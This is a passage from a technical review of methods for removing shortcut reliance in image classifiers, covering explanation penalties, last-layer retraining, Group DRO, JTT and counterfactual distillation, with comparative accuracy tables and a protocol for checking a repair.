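Averaging gradients over several noisy copies of an image, a method called SmoothGrad, also makes manipulation harder. Heo, Joo and Moon could shift these maps convincingly only by lowering the model's top-5 accuracy by about ten points. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) reports that ordinary training can make attributions robust with almost no overhead. But it proves that the benefit often does not carry over to attention-based attributions in transformers that use softmax attention, the standard kind. A stable map can also be unfaithful to the model, for example if it highlights the frame of every picture regardless of what the model uses.

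Altering the input with the mask does more to correct the model itself, because the loss then depends on the model's answers and not on an explanation map. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) does this without human masks, by searching for compact regions that change the model's decision and building new training images from them.

A model trained on altered inputs can still rely on the shortcut if the alterations only remove it. Suppose a patch always agrees with the label in the original images, and the engineer adds copies without the patch. The network can learn to use the patch when it is present and the object otherwise. This rule fits both kinds of image perfectly but fails when the patch doesn't match the label. This may be one reason object-only training gained only a few points.

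Training on patches with the wrong values, as in the perturbation method of Heo and colleagues, closes the loophole. They prove, again for Gaussian process regression, that changing the shortcut can then alter the output by at most an amount proportional to C. C is the largest distance, measured along the shortcut, between any possible input and the nearest one on which training has made the loss small. If training covers only red and blue patches, a green patch may still be far from any that the model has learned to ignore.

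Penalties applied inside the network have had mixed results. ActDiff compares activations before and after a large change to the image, so a flat gradient at the original image is not enough to satisfy it, and it improved the AUC on both sets of X-rays. The concept-direction penalty of Dreyer and colleagues still uses a gradient. It nearly eliminated the response along one direction but did not completely remove the hidden message's effect. A low penalty therefore needs the same independent checks as a tidy explanation map.

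### How to check a repair

These results suggest a protocol for someone who has, for example, fine-tuned a skin-lesion classifier to ignore band-aids.

1. **Build the right comparisons.** Besides the original model, the engineer should fine-tune one copy without the explanation term and another with random masks of the same size, using the same number of steps and the same search over λ. If the random masks work equally well, the real masks did not cause the gain. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, since a steep fall suggests general disruption.

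2. **Measure accuracy on a shifted test set.** It should include lesions of every class with and without band-aids, and band-aids that point to the wrong class. The engineer should choose λ on separate data and use the test set once. Other tests cannot replace this one. Across the question-answering models of Ying and colleagues, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on shifted answers. Accuracy on the relevant regions alone had a correlation of only 0.33, and adding all their "right reason" measures to ordinary accuracy did not improve the prediction. Their shift changed how often each answer occurred, however, so such measures may reveal more about a visual shortcut.

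3. **Test the object and the shortcut separately.** Accuracy should stay high on lesions alone and fall to chance on band-aids alone. The engineer should report both figures, because their difference can mislead. If object-only accuracy falls from 40% to 35% and shortcut-only accuracy from 70% to 20%, the difference improves by 45 points although the model has become worse at recognising lesions. The plain background should also differ from any used in training. Ying and colleagues found that training on the relevant regions raised accuracy on such inputs from 49% to 77%, but training on random regions raised it to 74%, so most of the gain came from practice with incomplete images. For shortcut-only images, the cover should not follow the lesion's outline, which could give away the class.

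4. **Use an explanation method that played no part in training.** It should work on a different principle. In the study by Dembinsky and colleagues, penalties on gradients improved other gradient-based maps much more reliably than maps made by hiding parts of the image. If the new map still highlights the band-aid, the repair probably changed little more than the old map. If it highlights the lesion, the engineer should still hide the lesion and the band-aid in turn and see which one changes the answer, because some of the manipulations by Heo, Joo and Moon shifted several kinds of map at once.

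## Side effects, and comparison with other repairs

A penalty that makes a skin-lesion classifier ignore band-aids changes weights it also uses for other purposes. The penalty can weaken the classifier's response to useful features, make it worse at recognising classes for which the penalised concept is valid evidence, and lower its accuracy on ordinary data. Simpler repairs, such as collecting better data or retraining the last layer, may remove the reliance on band-aids with less damage.

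### What a penalty can damage

Useful features suffer when the network encodes them together with the shortcut. Suppose one channel responds both to rulers and to the edge of a lesion, and the head multiplies it by a weight w. The task loss is ½(w − 1)² and the explanation term adds ½λw². Their sum is lowest at

w = 1 / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the head keeps half its response to both rulers and the lesion's edge. With λ = 99, it keeps 1% of each. No value of λ reduces one response without reducing the other. In a real network, other channels usually carry some of the same evidence, so a moderate λ may remove mostly the shortcut before a larger one starts to reduce accuracy.

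A penalty that covers every class score can harm classes that need the concept. In the timestamp experiment of Dreyer and colleagues, penalising only the tench score avoided harming the clock and scoreboard classes. The risk from penalising all classes grows with λ, because a larger λ gives the penalty more weight relative to the task loss, which would preserve the concept for classes that need it.

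A repair can lower accuracy on ordinary data without damaging the network, because the network stops using a shortcut that was informative there. Suppose the true feature predicts the label 80% of the time and the shortcut 95%. On ordinary data, a model that follows the shortcut is 95% accurate, and a perfectly repaired model, which uses only the true feature, is 80% accurate. If the shortcut later points to the wrong class 95% of the time, the first model's accuracy falls to 5%, while the repaired model's stays at 80%.

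Removing shortcuts can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained small networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four planted shortcuts that each agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. The networks reached 99.2% accuracy on similar test images, but accuracy based on the animal alone was only about 73%.

### Choosing λ

In the example with 80% and 95%, an engineer who chose λ by accuracy on ordinary validation data would choose zero. To find a better value, the engineer needs more than a few examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong class. For an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 32 percentage points with 2 examples, 6 with 50 and 3 with 200.

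Choosing settings is less reliable when such examples are scarce, as they were in Delzer and Bender's experiments. For RR-ClArC, the penalty on a concept direction, they searched over layers, ways of estimating the direction, and values of λ from 0.1 to 10 million. They chose the settings with the highest average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and shortcut. In most of their datasets, each rare combination had only two validation images, so a single image could change the score by 12.5 points. Where two combinations were rare, a model that guessed on those four images would get them all right one time in 16, so a search over 100 such models would find about six that did so by luck.

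In one test, the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. P-ClArC, which projects out the concept direction, worked best at the sixth layer on the test data but at the first layer on the validation data. In another test, networks had to recognise smiles in portraits with a misleading watermark. RR-ClArC reached an average group accuracy of 68.7% with true group labels and 57.0% with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters attribution maps. One of the 20 top-ranked models from the search with SpRAy labels would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels, so the poor labels harmed the choice of model more than the correction itself.

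An engineer without any counterexamples can limit the damage by choosing the strongest correction that keeps ordinary accuracy above a set level, much as Chefer and colleagues chose their learning rate. But the engineer can't tell from this whether the shortcut is gone. If the artefact is easy to copy, the engineer can make counterexamples by pasting it onto images of other classes.

### Removing one shortcut can expose another

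In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Their datasets include UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car, and ImageNet-W, which adds a watermark to ImageNet pictures. They proposed an ensemble of final layers as a remedy, rather than an explanation penalty.

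Alavi later tested several repairs on UrbanCars, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. One was Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2%. It closed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds but widened the gap caused by misleading objects to 16.4 points. None of the tested methods penalises attributions, so the results are only indirect evidence about explanation penalties.

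A linear model in the same paper shows how the effect can arise. Each cue adds its strength to the score when it agrees with the true label and subtracts it when it disagrees, and the answer is right if the total is above zero. If the cues are independent within each class, a cue that is right with probability p gets a strength of log(p/(1 − p)) from ordinary training. For example, a true feature that is right 88% of the time has a strength of 2, a background that is right 95% of the time has 3, and a watermark that is right 92% of the time has 2.5. The table shows the totals for these cues when the true feature is correct.

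| Which cue misleads | No correction | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2 − 3 + 2.5 = 1.5 | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 2 |
| Watermark only | 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 2 |
| Both | 2 − 3 − 2.5 = −3.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 2 |

Correcting the background makes the model fail on images where only the watermark misleads. The watermark's weight has not changed, but the background had previously outweighed it. The lowest total still improves, from −3.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that in this model correcting another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy. When two shortcuts carry similar information, correcting one can also increase the weight of the other, as happened with "mosque" in the comment classifier example.

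Experiments on photographs of birds were consistent with this account. The background and a watermark both predicted the label, and the correction replaced one or both at random during fine-tuning of a pretrained ResNet-50. Randomising only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Worst-group accuracy nevertheless rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and randomising both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%. The harm was much greater in the cat-and-dog networks with eight planted shortcuts. Correcting four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only uncorrected shortcuts were misleading.

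These corrections edit the training images, but the same arithmetic should apply to a penalty that removes one cue's influence. Alavi discloses using AI tools to help draft the proofs and run the experiments, so an independent check would be valuable.

Redundant shortcuts are also hard to detect. With eight shortcuts present, changing one rarely changed the prediction because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcut in three of five runs, while one that measured the change in the score found all eight. An engineer should therefore record scores as well as predictions, and test for shortcuts that the repair did not target. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that most evaluations confirm only that a model avoids the known shortcuts.

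### Repairs without an explanation penalty

The main alternatives change the data or the weight given to each example. They differ most in the information they require.

| Repair | Information needed | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation penalty | A mask, word list or concept direction, and counterexamples for choosing λ | Any layers the engineer leaves trainable | Slower training and a search over λ |
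| Curated fine-tuning data | Examples that weaken the correlation | Usually all layers | Collecting the examples |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a small balanced set | The final layer | A few epochs |
| Group-robust training | Group labels for all training and validation data | All layers | Often hundreds of epochs |
| Reweighting of errors (JTT) | Group labels for validation data | All layers | A second training run |
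| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | A person who can judge altered images | The final layer or more | Training an image generator and altering every image |

**Curated data.** Wang and Russakovsky tested how far the mix of fine-tuning data can offset a bias in the pretrained model. In one task, a network learned to recognise bags under the eyes, and women made up 20% of the people who had them. With 1,024 fine-tuning images in that proportion, the AUC was 0.88 and the false-positive rates for women and men differed by 46 percentage points. Raising women's share to 30% in the fine-tuning data, but not in the test data, reduced the gap to 27 points without changing the AUC. Raising it to 40% reduced the gap to 5 points but lowered the AUC to 0.85.

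Reweighting existing images to imitate the 40% share needed no new data, but it left a gap of 17 points, with an AUC of 0.86. In both cases, the 11 mixes tested included a good one, but an engineer would still need suitable validation data to find it.

Small changes to the fine-tuning data also helped with objects that look different around the world. An ImageNet-pretrained network recognised 8.4% of objects in a geographically diverse collection when 10% of its 128 fine-tuning images came from there, counting an answer as right if it was among the network's top five guesses. Doubling that share raised accuracy to 21.7%. Keeping the share at 10% but starting from a network pretrained on more diverse images raised it only to 13.1%.

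**Last-layer retraining.** Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes everything below the final layer and retrains that layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. It assumes that the frozen layers already compute the true feature and that the final layer gives it too little weight. In the original work, the balanced set came from data the network had not seen and was up to a quarter the size of the training set.

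Reusing training images can make the method ineffective. If the network has memorised an image and gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's score is only −0.01, so the final layer hardly changes. The size of the rarest group also limits the size of the balanced set. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that each additional shortcut divides the data into smaller groups. For instance, if three independent shortcuts are each right 95% of the time, they are all wrong on only one image in 8,000.

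**Group-robust training.** Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted for deep networks, gives more weight to groups whose recent loss has been high. It can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392. A large network can still reach a low loss on the small group by memorising it, so the method relies on strong weight decay or early stopping.

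### Head-to-head comparisons

Delzer and Bender compared two of these alternatives with three explanation-based methods, including counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which adds altered images to the training data when a teacher says that the true class has not changed. The table shows average group accuracy in per cent. All methods except CFKD, which doesn't use group labels, were given the true ones. In datasets marked "one class", the shortcut was unevenly distributed in only one of the two classes.

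| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright square, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer, tissue colour | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer, tissue colour (one class) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
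| Follicle stage, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Average of all nine tests | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

CFKD did best overall, but it was the only method with access to information from a network trained on balanced data, which served as its teacher in place of a human expert. Bender is also one of the inventors of CFKD. The comparison of RR-ClArC with Group DRO and DFR is more even, because all three used the same group labels. RR-ClArC was about eight points better than Group DRO on average, though its search over settings was much larger.

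The design put DFR at a particular disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender took DFR's balanced set from the training images, usually only eight per group. In most cases the network already classified all of them correctly. The follicle data provided 93 images per group, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. On this task DFR came close to CFKD and had the best worst-group accuracy, 70.8% compared with 66.7% for the other corrections.

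When SpRAy supplied the labels instead, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicles, worse than the uncorrected network. For four of the nine datasets, SpRAy produced either no usable labels or labels too poor to include in the comparison. None of these networks started from pretrained weights.

P-ClArC usually needed only a minute or two of fine-tuning. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 epochs. Group DRO often needed several hundred, though none of its runs took more than two hours on these small datasets. CFKD required the most computation.

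For pretrained networks, the closest comparison between an attribution penalty and Group DRO comes from Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*. They train one network to predict the label and another to predict the shortcut, such as the background. The loss penalises similarity between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps, so the method needs labels for the shortcut but no masks. Training treats the gradients inside Grad-CAM as constants, which avoids differentiating twice. Both networks are initialised with ImageNet weights, and the penalty applies from the start of fine-tuning, so the method is meant to prevent reliance on the shortcut rather than repair a network that has already learned it.

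The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for the version that compares the maps by mean absolute error. The dog tests use synthetic pictures from the Spawrious dataset, in which breeds appear against different backgrounds in training and testing.

| Training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | Dogs, easy | Dogs, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | 63.8 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 54.4 |
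| Map-overlap penalty | 67.6 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 66.3 |

The 12-point lead on the hard dog test is uncertain because the standard deviation over three runs was 8.7 points. Four other versions of the penalty scored between 38.0% and 64.3% on the same test. Balanced sampling also accounts for much of the gain over ordinary training. In a preliminary test on Waterbirds, the same penalty reached 53.4% on validation data with random sampling and 85.7% with equal sampling of groups. Medina and colleagues do not report results for ordinary training with equal sampling, a comparison that would show what the penalty itself adds.

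Alavi compared the non-explanation methods on ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks, again measuring worst-group accuracy. "Exact edits" replace the shortcut using the separate image parts the dataset was built from. "Generated edits" come from an automatic image editor.

| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Blond hair, gender | Dogs, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 34.1 |
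| JTT | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 | 26.6 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 40.2 |
| DFR | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 44.1 |
| Exact edits | 94.0 | 94.1 | not possible | not possible |
| Generated edits | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 46.5 |

DFR beat Group DRO on all four datasets, although Group DRO did better on average with networks trained from scratch. Exact edits did better still where they were possible, but generated edits were less reliable. On the bird and car datasets, many accepted edits had failed to change the background. Results from different papers are hard to combine. On the hard dog test, ordinary training scored 54.9% in one study and 34.1% in the other, a larger difference than most of the methods produced.

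No comparison here tests an attribution penalty against DFR with enough held-out data, or against CFKD on a pretrained network. There is also no test of whether the effort of drawing masks would be better spent on new fine-tuning examples. The closest evidence favours simple changes to the data. In Rieger and colleagues' skin-cancer experiment, leaving out the images with patches gave most of the improvement that their penalty did.

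### Conditions that favour each repair

If an engineer can collect counterexamples, fine-tuning on curated data is a sensible first repair. It needs no mask or explanation weight, and the engineer can test the result with the same kind of data. Fine-tuning on images from the new setting outperformed the hand edits to a concept layer that Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested. Collecting data is less attractive when the counterexamples are cases of rare diseases or belong to another hospital.

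If group labels already exist, last-layer retraining is worth trying first because it takes little compute, provided that the frozen layers contain the true feature. Alavi tested this condition by retraining only the last layer on edited images. With the pretrained bird network, worst-group accuracy reached 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from training all layers. With the cat-and-dog network trained from scratch, it reached only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from training all layers. A poor result on held-out balanced data suggests that more layers should be trained, with Group DRO if every group has enough examples to keep the network from just memorising them.

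Explanation penalties have their clearest advantage when the shortcut matches the label in every training image but a person can say where the shortcut is. DFR and Group DRO then have nothing to balance because some groups are empty, whereas a mask still distinguishes the true feature from the shortcut. The language-guided masks of Petryk and colleagues gained most in this case. Masks suit shortcuts such as a stamp or a band-aid, while a change in colour or brightness is better represented by a concept direction, which can be estimated only if at least one class has images both with and without the feature.

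CFKD can also work when some groups are empty, and nobody has to name or locate the shortcut in advance. But it needs a reliable judge and a generator that can change the shortcut without changing the true class. In Alavi's bird experiment, mistakes by the judge greatly lowered worst-group accuracy when the edits covered only the background. It fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the accepted edits had swapped in a bird of the other class but kept the old label.
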